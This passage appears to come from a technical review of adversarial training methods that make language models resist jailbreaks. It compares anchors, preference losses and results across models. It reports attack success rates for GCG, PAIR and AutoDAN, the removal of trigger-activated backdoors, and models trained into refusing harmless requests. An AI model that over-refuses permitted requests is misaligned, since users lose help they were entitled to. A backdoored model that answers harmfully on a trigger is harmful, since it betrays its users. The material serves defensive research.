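This too is zero at the start. When the cake model's probability of "Sorry" is 0.50, as in the table, a step lowers that logit by 0.73, more than either of the other anchors does. But the factor p_j weakens the pull toward any token that the model has almost stopped using, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out. If "Sorry" has reached 0.99 and the other two openings have shrunk to 0.008 and 0.002, a step lowers the logit of "Sorry" by only 0.07, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary KL anchor. Sampling can't make up for this, since nearly all the sampled responses begin with "Sorry". Reverse KL therefore looks better suited to preventing a collapse into refusal than to undoing one.

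Akhondzadeh and colleagues also replace the reference model with the newly trained model after each of several training iterations. The anchor therefore penalizes drift within an iteration but not drift from earlier ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, XSTest compliance fell from 84.0% to 31.2% over five iterations. The changing reference may have contributed to this drop, but they did not test a fixed one.

### Cross-entropy and KL in trained models

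The argument for switching to KL originated in the LAT experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues. They suggested that KL might preserve capabilities better when the benign data are of low quality relative to the model being trained, and reported that it generally gave better results. Their published runs don't test this, because they used cross-entropy for Llama-2 and KL for Llama-3. Compliance with benign requests fell from 97.6% to 96.2% for Llama-2 and from 100% to 99.8% for Llama-3. Both drops are small, and the difference between them could come from the change of model.

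*MixAT* compares the anchors on a single model, Zephyr-7B. Dékány and colleagues trained it with the LAT code, once with each anchor, and tested the resulting models on 40 harmful requests. Besides the benchmarks already described, they used ARC-Easy, which has multiple-choice science questions, and MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores open-ended answers.

| Zephyr-7B | Worst-case ASR | XSTest compliance | HARMLESS | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench |
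|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 56.2% | 81.0% | 61.4 |
| LAT with KL | 97.5% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 62.1 |
| LAT with cross-entropy | 52.5% | 38.4% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.7% | 54.4 |

The KL model had 93.2% XSTest compliance, compared with 38.4% for the cross-entropy model. But at least one attack still succeeded against the KL model on 39 of the 40 requests, so it had kept its helpfulness partly by staying nearly as easy to jailbreak as before. The cross-entropy model was much more robust. The two runs made different trade-offs between robustness and helpfulness, and a heavier or lighter anchor might have moved either one toward the other.

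A gap of this kind can arise without a difference in the anchor. The LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released for Llama-3-8B has an XSTest compliance of 63.6% and a worst-case ASR of 40.0%. Dékány and colleagues trained their own version with the public code, also with KL, and got 84.4% and 67.5%. They describe LAT as difficult to tune because small gains in robustness greatly reduce compliance. Random variation can be just as large. Their own method, trained on Zephyr-7B with three different random seeds, had XSTest scores of 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%.

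The cross-entropy model's MMLU score is also odd, because it is at the level of guessing among four options, yet its MT-Bench score is about as good as CAT's (53.7), and CAT kept its MMLU score. Perhaps training damaged the model's knowledge less than its ability to pick an option. A shift toward UltraChat's style is an unlikely cause, because Zephyr's developers had already fine-tuned it on UltraChat.

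The MT-Bench scores are better evidence for KL because the pattern holds on all three models that Dékány and colleagues trained separately with CAT, using cross-entropy, and with LAT, using KL.

| MT-Bench score | Undefended | CAT, cross-entropy | LAT, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 61.4 | 53.7 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.3 | 65.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.3 | 71.8 | 82.6 |

The KL model was also more robust on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Its worst-case ASR was 67.5% on Llama-3 and 75.0% on Qwen2.5, compared with 82.5% and 92.5% for the other model. Weaker protection therefore can't explain why its answers kept more of their quality there.

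Over-refusal does not seem to explain the drop under cross-entropy either. Dékány and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased harmful prompts with the same cross-entropy anchor but no embedding attacks. The resulting Llama-3-8B model answered all of HARMLESS and 84.4% of XSTest, but its MT-Bench score fell to 58.6. This would be expected if fine-tuning on UltraChat answers itself makes a well-tuned model write worse.

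The comparison between LAT and CAT calls for caution, however, because the two methods use different attacks and harmful data, and LAT ran for 100 updates while CAT ran for 760. The result is also reversed on the science questions in ARC-Easy, where LAT with KL scored 57.9% for Llama-3-8B and CAT scored 79.7%.

Hu and colleagues adopted KL, citing their own preliminary experiments and Sheshadri and colleagues. Because they dropped the cut-offs at the same time, one can't tell from their results what KL contributed. A proper test would vary the weight of each anchor on the same model and compare the results at equal robustness. Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the KL term but have no matching runs with cross-entropy.

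### Taking the anchor away

Akhondzadeh and colleagues isolated the effect of having an anchor more cleanly by removing the benign term. Their four runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used the same pool of attacks and differed only in the loss on attacked prompts and the anchor. The self-distillation runs used the reverse KL anchor. The supervised runs used cross-entropy on the original model's most likely answers to UltraChat prompts. This removes the pull toward UltraChat's style but still makes the model more certain of its most likely wording. The researchers then continued the anchored supervised run for two more iterations.

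| Loss on attacked prompts | Anchor | Iterations | XSTest compliance | Worst-case ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0 | 80.0% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Self-distillation | yes | 1 | 75.6% | 98% | 63.9% |
| Self-distillation | no | 1 | 0.0% | 1% | 63.0% |
| Supervised refusal | yes | 1 | 40.4% | 51% | 63.9% |
| Supervised refusal | yes | 2 | 6.8% | 42% | 63.8% |
| Supervised refusal | yes | 3 | 3.6% | 2% | 63.5% |
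| Supervised refusal | no | 1 | 1.2% | 4% | 63.5% |

The two models trained without an anchor refused nearly everything, which also made them nearly impossible to jailbreak. The anchor prevented this collapse in the first iteration but removed much of the robustness. Anchored self-distillation kept 75.6% compliance, while at least one attack still worked on 98 of the 100 test requests.

The longer supervised run allows a fairer comparison, at about the same robustness. After three iterations with the anchor, the worst-case ASR was 2% and the model answered 9 of the 250 XSTest prompts. After one iteration without the anchor, the worst-case ASR was 4% and the model answered 3. In this setting, the anchor delayed the collapse in XSTest answers but did not prevent it. MMLU did not reveal the collapse, staying within a point of its original value throughout.

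These are single runs, and the anchor in the longer one was cross-entropy on general chat at one fixed weight. There is no pair of equally robust runs with and without the reverse KL anchor. The main Llama run with that anchor reached a worst-case ASR of 8% while answering 44.0% of XSTest, so a model can be about this robust without refusing everything. But that run also used different benign prompts, a lower learning rate and an instruction telling the reference model to refuse the harmful requests.

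### Which benign prompts to use

An anchor directly protects only the behaviour that its prompts elicit. UltraChat covers everyday chat, while the harmful training prompts are mostly short commands on dangerous subjects. Neither set contains harmless prompts that look like those commands, such as "Tell me how to kill a linux process", so a model can do well on both sets by refusing anything that resembles one.

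Akhondzadeh and colleagues anchored a Qwen2.5-14B model on UltraChat alone, and its errors fit this description. After training, it refused 68% of the XSTest prompts that play on a word with a second, harmless meaning, up from 8% before. Refusals of prompts that apply a violent verb to a harmless target rose from 4% to 80%. Each category has only 25 prompts, but the model refused 15 more in the first and 19 more in the second.

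The natural remedy is to include safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. For their main Llama run, Akhondzadeh and colleagues took 500 anchor prompts from UltraChat and 250 each from FalseReject and PHTest, two collections of such prompts. General chat is still useful in the mixture, because prompts that resemble harmful ones cover only a narrow part of what a model can do.

The evidence that the mixture helps is weak. After one iteration, the Llama model with the mixed anchor had an XSTest compliance of 73.2% and a worst-case ASR of 93%, compared with 75.6% and 98% for the one anchored on UltraChat alone. These results show no clear benefit, but both models were still close to the original, and the runs also differed in learning rate, attack pool and the instruction to the reference model. Over the full runs, the Llama model ended at 44.0% compliance and the Qwen model, anchored on UltraChat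 alone, at 31.2%, but this gap could be due to the different models rather than the anchors.

The choice between cross-entropy and KL also matters more when the data includes look-alike prompts, because either KL anchor trains the model to keep refusing any that the original model refuses. It would make sense to drop those prompts before training, or to use cross-entropy on helpful answers for the look-alike prompts and KL for general chat.

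Whatever mixture of benign data is used for training, it must exclude the test prompts. Hu and colleagues compared their models with circuit breakers, a defence that redirects the internal representations behind harmful answers. On Llama-3-8B, the circuit-breaker model answered 67.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, slightly more than the original model's 66.0%, while CAT, LAT, DAT and a version of MixAT all scored between 44% and 47%. But Hu and colleagues report that the circuit-breaker model was trained on XSTest, so its score probably reflects what it learned from those prompts and is weak evidence of how it handles other harmless requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by checking that neither FalseReject nor PHTest shares a prompt with XSTest. Such a check can still miss close paraphrases, which are likely when several datasets contain harmless uses of the word "kill".

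## Using a preference loss instead

CAPO, the second method that Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, has fewer settings than the three-term loss. It merges the toward and away losses into a single preference loss with its own stopping point, and it has no utility anchor. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one because the loss itself keeps the model close to the original. They draw this argument from ordinary preference training, in which people compare two answers to a prompt and the model learns to favour the kind they choose.

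### Direct preference optimization

The older way to train on preferences takes two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to people's choices. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score r while penalizing its distance from the reference model p₀:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

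A larger β makes it more costly to move away from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The objective has a known solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

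$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here p* is the best model and Z(x) is the rescaling constant, which depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the chance that a person prefers y to ŷ depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a comparison of two gaps, where a gap is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one:

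$$h = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)}}_{\text{trained model's gap}} - \underbrace{\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}}_{\text{reference model's gap}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns any number into a probability. The trained model and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so h is zero. The loss falls as the trained model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does.

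A training step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)\big]$$

If y is a refusal and ŷ a harmful answer, the bracketed term gives the same step as equally weighted toward and away losses. DPO only scales this step, by a factor that shrinks as h grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor, which is consistent with the trouble that the plain away loss caused in CAT.

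### Identity preference optimization

In safety training, the refusal is always the preferred response. The Bradley–Terry model can express this certainty only as an infinite difference in reward, so the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows. Raising β changes how fast the factor shrinks, but no value of β gives the loss a minimum at a finite h. The penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore fails in this kind of adversarial training.

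Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, developed identity preference optimization (IPO) as an alternative. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes their reasoning, DPO loses a source of regularization when it drops the separate reward model, and may converge to a model that always gives the same answer. IPO replaces the reward with the probability of winning a comparison:

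$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

where μ is a fixed source of competing answers and τ plays the part of β. A probability can't exceed 1, whereas the reward implicit in DPO has no upper limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as the intuitive reason that DPO over-optimizes and IPO does not: an unbounded reward can outweigh any KL penalty.

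The bound produces a finite target for h. At the optimum, h equals 1/τ times the difference between the two answers' chances of winning. Suppose μ produces the refusal and the harmful answer equally often, and the refusal always wins. Against a random competitor, the refusal wins three quarters of the time (half of its comparisons are ties with itself, which count as half a win) and the harmful answer one quarter. The difference is ½, so the target is 1/(2τ). IPO trains toward it with a squared error:

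$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The next table compares how strongly the two losses push h upward when β and τ are both 0.25, which sets IPO's target at 2 nats. A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural.

| h | Push from DPO | Push from IPO |
|---|---|---|
| −13 | 0.24 | 30 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | −16 |

DPO gives an example that is 13 nats behind the reference model only about twice the weight of one that is level with it, and the weight never quite reaches zero. IPO gives the most weight to the examples furthest from the target. Past the target, it reverses and makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal. A CAT cut-off almost switches a term off but never reverses it. The absolute sizes in the table matter little in practice because Xhonneux and colleagues cap the length of the gradient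 and use an optimizer that rescales it, but neither step changes the relative weight of the examples within a batch.

### Building CAPO

CAPO is IPO with the trained model under attack. The reference model still sees the clean prompt:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)} - \log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

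The paper writes β where IPO's own notation has τ. The attack is the same as in CAT.

The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of the loss. The sign is correct for DPO, which maximizes log σ(βh), but this loss is a squared error, and minimizing its negative would drive h away from the target. If an attack has brought h to −13, the printed formula would push it lower still and so train the model to comply. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* repeats the sign when it restates the formula. The published CAPO models did become more robust, so the mistake is presumably in the formula and not in the code.

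This example uses β = 0.25, the value that Xhonneux and colleagues list for both of their CAPO models, and a harmful request that the original model would normally refuse. On the clean prompt, the reference gap is +4, which makes the refusal e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the harmful answer. The attack brings the trained model's gap down to −9. Then h is −9 − 4 = −13, which is 15 below the target of 2, so the loss is 15² = 225. The loss reaches zero when the attacked gap is +6, which makes the refusal about 400 times as likely as the harmful answer under attack.

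These ratios are based on log-probabilities summed over whole responses, as in the formula. If the code averages over tokens instead, a gap of 6 means 6 per token, which is a far stricter requirement. The paper doesn't specify whether the code sums or averages for either CAPO or CAT.

### Keeping the reference model clean

One could also give the reference model the attacked prompt, which might seem a more natural comparison because both models would then receive the same input. In the example, the reference gap would start at −9, the same as the trained model's.

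| Prompt for the reference model | Reference gap | Initial h | Initial loss | Attacked gap at zero loss | More likely answer at zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +4 | −13 | 225 | +6 | Refusal, about 400 times |
| Attacked | −9 | 0 | 4 | −7 | Harmful answer, about 1,100 times |

If the reference model were attacked, the loss would reach its minimum while the model still overwhelmingly favoured the harmful answer. Every example would also start with a loss of 4, however well the attack had worked on it.

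This is a case of a general result in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). The paper rewrites IPO as regression of the model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers to a fixed margin above the reference model's gap. It proves that if the reference gap is below −1/(2τ), a model with zero loss still ranks the two answers in the wrong order. An attack strong enough to be worth training on will usually push the reference gap below −2, which is the threshold when τ = 0.25.

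Xhonneux and colleagues give a different reason for using a clean reference model. They found that attacking the reference model made training unstable with the DPO form of the loss, and suggest that the clean model gives roughly the right log-probabilities for the safe answer. They compare this with advice from Rafailov and colleagues, who fit the reference model to the preferred answers when the model that generated the data is unavailable. The two cases are only loosely alike, because Rafailov and colleagues were correcting a mismatch between the reference model and the source of the answers, whereas here the mismatch would come from the prompt.

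A clean reference model also takes less compute. Its gap for a given training item never changes, so it can be computed once before training, whereas an attacked reference gap would need recomputing after every attack.

The theorem also applies to clean prompts. Some models comply with undisguised harmful requests. If the clean reference gap is −5, CAPO's target for the attacked gap is −3, and the loss reaches zero while the harmful answer is still 20 times as likely as the refusal. CAT does not have this weakness, because its cut-offs are fixed regardless of how the original model behaved.

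### Does the loss limit KL divergence?

According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the CAPO loss "implicitly minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence" from the original model, which stops the trained model from collapsing into refusing everything. This claim has a basis, since IPO starts from an objective with a KL penalty, but that doesn't establish that benign data are unnecessary.

The penalty in that objective limits drift only on the training prompts. Preference training normally uses a broad mixture of prompts, so the penalty covers much of what people ask. CAPO's prompts are all harmful, so its loss, like the toward and away losses without an anchor, does not penalize a model that refuses every benign prompt.

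Even on the harmful prompts, the loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two particular answers. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both probabilities by the same number doesn't change the DPO or IPO loss. Many different models therefore have the same loss, including some that are far from the reference model.

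The three openings from the earlier examples make this concrete. The original model starts with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Sure" 6% and "Of course" 4%, so "Sorry" is 15 times as likely as "Sure". With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when "Sorry" is 15 × e², or about 111, times as likely. Both of these models satisfy it under attack:

| Model | Sorry | Sure | Of course | KL divergence from the original |
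|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.0009 | 0.8991 | 2.6 |

Model B complies about 90% of the time. Like the toward and away losses at equal weight, CAPO therefore doesn't account for other ways to give a harmful answer. Real training starts from a particular model, and gradient updates change the probabilities of related wordings together, so the result may well be closer to model A, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

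To fix IPO, Jiang and colleagues propose a separate term that raises the probability of answers in the data used to train the reference model. This restores the cross-entropy utility term that CAPO removes.

CAPO's finite target probably protects it, because the loss stops pushing once an attacked prompt reaches the required gap. This puts less pressure on the model to refuse everything than toward and away losses without cut-offs do. But the protection depends on where the target lies. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied β and the attack radius on Gemma-2B, some of the resulting CAPO models were highly robust but had no utility left.

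### Results on Gemma and Phi-3

CAPO's original results come from two small models, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. For 40 harmful requests, the table gives the success rates of GCG, PAIR and an in-context attack that puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request.

| Model | HARMLESS | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | GCG | PAIR | In-context attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, undefended | 97.5% | 69.4% | 8.14 | 25% | 40% | 85% |
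| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 65% | 67.3% | 7.39 | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 90% | 67.2% | 7.53 | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-2B, undefended | 100% | 38.9% | 5.76 | 70% | 27.5% | 42% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 100% | 38.3% | 4.64 | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 100% | 37.5% | 4.58 | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

On Phi-3, CAPO looks much better than CAT. The model trained with CAPO answered 36 of the 40 benign requests in HARMLESS, compared with 26 for the one trained with CAT, and PAIR never succeeded against it. It refused 2 of 5,700 MMLU questions asked in chat form, while the CAT model refused 20. The in-context attack still succeeded on seven requests, contrary to the claim that the CAPO model resisted every attack. On Gemma, the two methods performed about equally, though CAPO was weaker against GCG. The other differences were small.

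Another test used harmful requests reworded politely ("Could you please…"). After CAPO training, the success rate of these requests fell from 25% to 0% on Phi-3 but rose from 5% to 10% on Gemma. The test used a few dozen prompts, so the increase on Gemma could easily be chance.

The comparison between CAPO and CAT does not isolate the effect of the loss. Each CAPO update used 64 harmful prompts and each CAT update about eight, because seven eighths of CAT's data were benign. Over all of training, CAPO trained on roughly 23,000 attacked prompts and CAT on 6,200, and CAPO used more than twice as much computation in total. The attack radii listed for the two methods also differ. For CAPO on Phi-3, the table of settings gives β as 0.25 but the text beneath it gives 0.5, which would halve the target to 1 nat. Any of these may partly explain CAPO's advantage on Phi-3.

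The paper's results table also has a Zephyr-7B row that is almost certainly mislabelled as CAPO, with success rates of 5% for GCG and 10% for PAIR. The paper describes CAPO training only for Gemma and Phi-3, lists Zephyr's settings under CAT, and attributes the 10% PAIR result to CAT in its main text. The row is therefore not evidence that CAPO works on a seven-billion-parameter model.

### Training without attacks

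In the earlier ablation, fine-tuning Gemma-2B with IPO but without attacks added almost no robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues repeated this ablation on Phi-3-mini. On both models, they also tried negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from research on making models forget. NPO lowers the probability of rejected answers and uses no preferred answers. The table shows the change in percentage points from each undefended model.

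| Model and loss | GCG success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, IPO | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, IPO | +2.5 | −4.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, NPO | −2.5 | −6.4 |

A change of 2.5 points is one request out of 40, so neither loss made a visible difference to robustness. On Phi-3, both lowered MMLU accuracy more than CAPO did.

The margin calculation suggests why IPO failed. In the earlier example, the trained model starts with a gap of +4 nats without an attack, and the loss is minimized at +6, so training adds only 2 nats. If an attack still lowers the gap by 13, the gap ends at −7, which is also where training with an attacked reference model would have ended.

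### CAPO on larger models

The best comparison on larger models comes from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper mainly proposes a way to give hard examples more weight, but it also retrained plain CAT and CAPO with their public code as baselines. It tested them with unmodified harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

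| Model | Method | Direct request | Human jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | Average ASR | HARMLESS | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Undefended | 82.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.6% | 100% | 59.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 90.0% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 25.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 97.5% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Undefended | 80.0% | 77.5% | 95.0% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 54.4% |
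| Mistral-7B | CAT | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 67.5% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 44.1% | 97.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Undefended | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 32.5% | 11.3% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 32.5% | 10.6% | 97.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.0% | 45.8% |

On Zephyr, CAPO kept slightly more utility than CAT, but attacks succeeded against it three times as often. On Mistral, it was worse than CAT by every measure in the table. On Llama-2, CAPO stopped every attack, while CAT barely improved on the undefended model. However, CAPO also refused six of the 40 HARMLESS requests, compared with one for CAT.

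CAPO's dependence on the original model may explain much of this pattern. Undefended Llama-2 already refused nearly every direct harmful request, so its clean reference gaps were probably positive, which would mean it had to refuse to meet CAPO's targets. Undefended Mistral and Zephyr complied with about four in five direct requests. If many of their reference gaps were negative, CAPO could meet its target on those requests without teaching the model to refuse. Mistral still answered 27 of 40 direct harmful requests after CAPO, but only one after CAT.

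This explanation can't be complete. Zephyr started out as compliant as Mistral but improved much more, and on Mistral plain requests succeeded more often than jailbreaks, which the explanation does not predict. The gap also compares one fixed refusal with one fixed harmful answer, so it need not match what the model would actually write. The CAPO paper also gives no settings for Mistral, and its appendix has the placeholder "X" in place of that model's β. Measuring the clean reference gaps before training would test the explanation with little compute. If the explanation is right, the fix is to use a fixed target for the attacked gap, or to raise the reference gap to some minimum on every harmful prompt.

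The 2026 tests did not include PAIR, the attack against which CAPO had its clearest advantage on Phi-3. The Llama-2 result confirms that CAPO can be very robust on a larger model, but it also weakens the case for leaving out the anchor. The two reweighted versions of CAPO on Zephyr weaken it too, since they answered only 55% and 47.5% of HARMLESS.

### A second CAPO baseline, and DPO on attacked text

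Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, also trained CAPO for comparison, on a newer version of Mistral-7B and on Llama-3-8B. Their method, adversarial preference learning (APL), applies DPO to harmful prompts whose text has been rewritten by a second language model, the attacker. The attacker writes eight versions of each prompt, and the defender trains on the one that most favours the harmful answer. The table also includes two attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, either with no examples (zero-shot) or with five successful examples (few-shot).

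| Model | Method | Direct request | Zero-shot | Few-shot | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Undefended | 56.3% | 46.3% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO, no attack | 32.5% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 33.8% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 53.8% |
| Mistral-7B | APL | 11.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Undefended | 7.5% | 14.0% | 17.5% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, no attack | 6.3% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 16.3% |
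| Llama-3-8B | CAPO | 7.5% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | APL | 6.3% | 11.0% | 6.3% | 13.8% |

CAPO did little better than ordinary DPO on Mistral, and on Llama-3 it was more vulnerable to GCG than the undefended model. These results are weak evidence against the loss, because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of the CAPO paper's. On Llama-3 the success rates for direct and zero-shot requests didn't change, which suggests that training hardly changed the model. Wang and colleagues also trained on general preference data about harmlessness, in which the rejected answer is only the worse of two and may not be harmful, so it may not be a useful target for an attack.

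In APL, the reference model receives the attacked prompt, and training still worked. This is less risky with DPO than with IPO because DPO has no fixed target margin. Wang and colleagues also used β values as low as 0.01, at which the gradient with respect to h stays near its initial size until h reaches many tens of nats.

APL scores an attack by the defender's preference for the harmful answer minus α times the reference model's preference for it on the same prompt. With α = 1, an attack that works equally well on both models scores zero. This setting gave the lowest harmlessness score of those tested, with a judge preferring the trained model's answers to the original model's 65% of the time, compared with 83% for α = 0.2. CAPO has the same problem when its reference model is attacked, because a weakness shared by both models cancels out. The scores are based on only 60 prompts and don't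 rise or fall steadily with α, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The gain in robustness came with more refusals. On Mistral, APL's refusal rate on XSTest was 40.9%, up from 20.0%, while CAPO's was 28.7%. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/450 and few are multiples of 1/250, so Wang and colleagues probably used all 450 prompts, including the 200 unsafe ones that a model should refuse. If so, the increase includes both desirable refusals and over-refusals.

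### DPO with perturbed activations

Sheshadri and colleagues used a preference loss for a different problem, removing backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, and then gives harmful answers. They tried to remove the backdoors from five such models without knowing the triggers, using DPO alone and DPO combined with LAT, their method of perturbing internal activations. As in their jailbreak defence, the attack minimizes the training loss with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. As in CAPO, the reference model is not attacked.

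DPO alone did little to weaken the backdoors in most of the models, and it made one stronger. Adding the perturbations worked far better on all five models. For the model with the trigger "SpyL4bb", the average safety score with the trigger present was −7.0 before training, −1.3 after DPO and +2.8 after DPO with perturbations. Compared with DPO alone, adding the perturbations lowered MMLU accuracy by at most one percentage point in nine of the ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the other.

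Unlike CAPO, this method has an anchor. To stabilize training, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated the attacked pairs with unattacked pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers, also trained with DPO. This applies the reference model and the preference loss to benign prompts too, where limiting drift can protect ordinary use. It would be simple to extend CAPO in the same way by adding an IPO term on benign pairs, with no attack. This would give up the saving in data that motivated CAPO, but would keep the relative loss on harmful prompts and its stopping point.

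## Measuring over-refusal and lost helpfulness

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless we also know how the model treats harmless requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen2.5-14B with the same attacks, so we can compare both their attack success rates and their responses to harmless requests.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Worst-case ASR | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
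|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| DAT, then self-distillation | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation made the model much harder to break than DAT did, but the model also answered far fewer harmless prompts, so some of the extra robustness may come from refusing more often. The last row is better evidence of a real gain. That model answered slightly more of XSTest than the self-distilled one, so a greater tendency to refuse doesn't explain why attacks succeeded on 1 request in 100 instead of 14 in 100.

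MMLU scores barely reflect the loss of helpfulness. The self-distilled model scores within a point of the undefended one on MMLU but fails to answer more than two thirds of the safe XSTest prompts.

### Why multiple-choice scores miss refusals

Chat software wraps every message in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Developers train models to refuse in this format. The standard scripts for MMLU and ARC usually leave the template out and give the model a question as plain text to continue. A model can therefore refuse most requests in chat and still score well on these benchmarks, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out. Safety tests normally use the template, so a paper's robustness and utility scores may reflect different behavior from the same model.

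ARC hides refusals in another way too. The script never asks the model to write anything. It computes how likely the model finds each listed answer a to the question q, and takes the most likely one as the model's choice:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_4\}} \log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

Suppose a model would reply "Sorry" to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.97, give the correct answer with probability 0.02, and give one of the three wrong answers with probability 0.01. The correct answer is the most likely of the four, so the model gets full marks for a question it would refuse 97 times out of 100.

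Xhonneux and colleagues showed in 2024 that testing a model without its chat template can miss over-refusal. Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3% of undefended Zephyr-7B. The researchers also asked the models 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects in chat form and counted the refusals. Undefended Zephyr refused none of the 5,700 questions, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308. These counts may be too low, because the researchers seem to have searched for the word "Sorry", which would miss refusals worded differently.

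Turning the template on does not fix the accuracy score by itself. Dékány and colleagues ran both benchmarks with and without it.

| Zephyr-7B | MMLU, no template | MMLU, template | ARC-Easy, no template | ARC-Easy, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 56.2% | 55.6% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 54.8% | 55.2% | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| R2D2 | 56.1% | 47.8% | 80.1% | 71.8% |

Using the template revealed some of the damage to R2D2, whose MMLU score fell by 8.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the undefended model. But the CAT model's score rose slightly, even though a model of this kind refused 217 questions in the earlier test. If the script compares the likelihoods of the options, as in the formula, a refusal can't lower the score.

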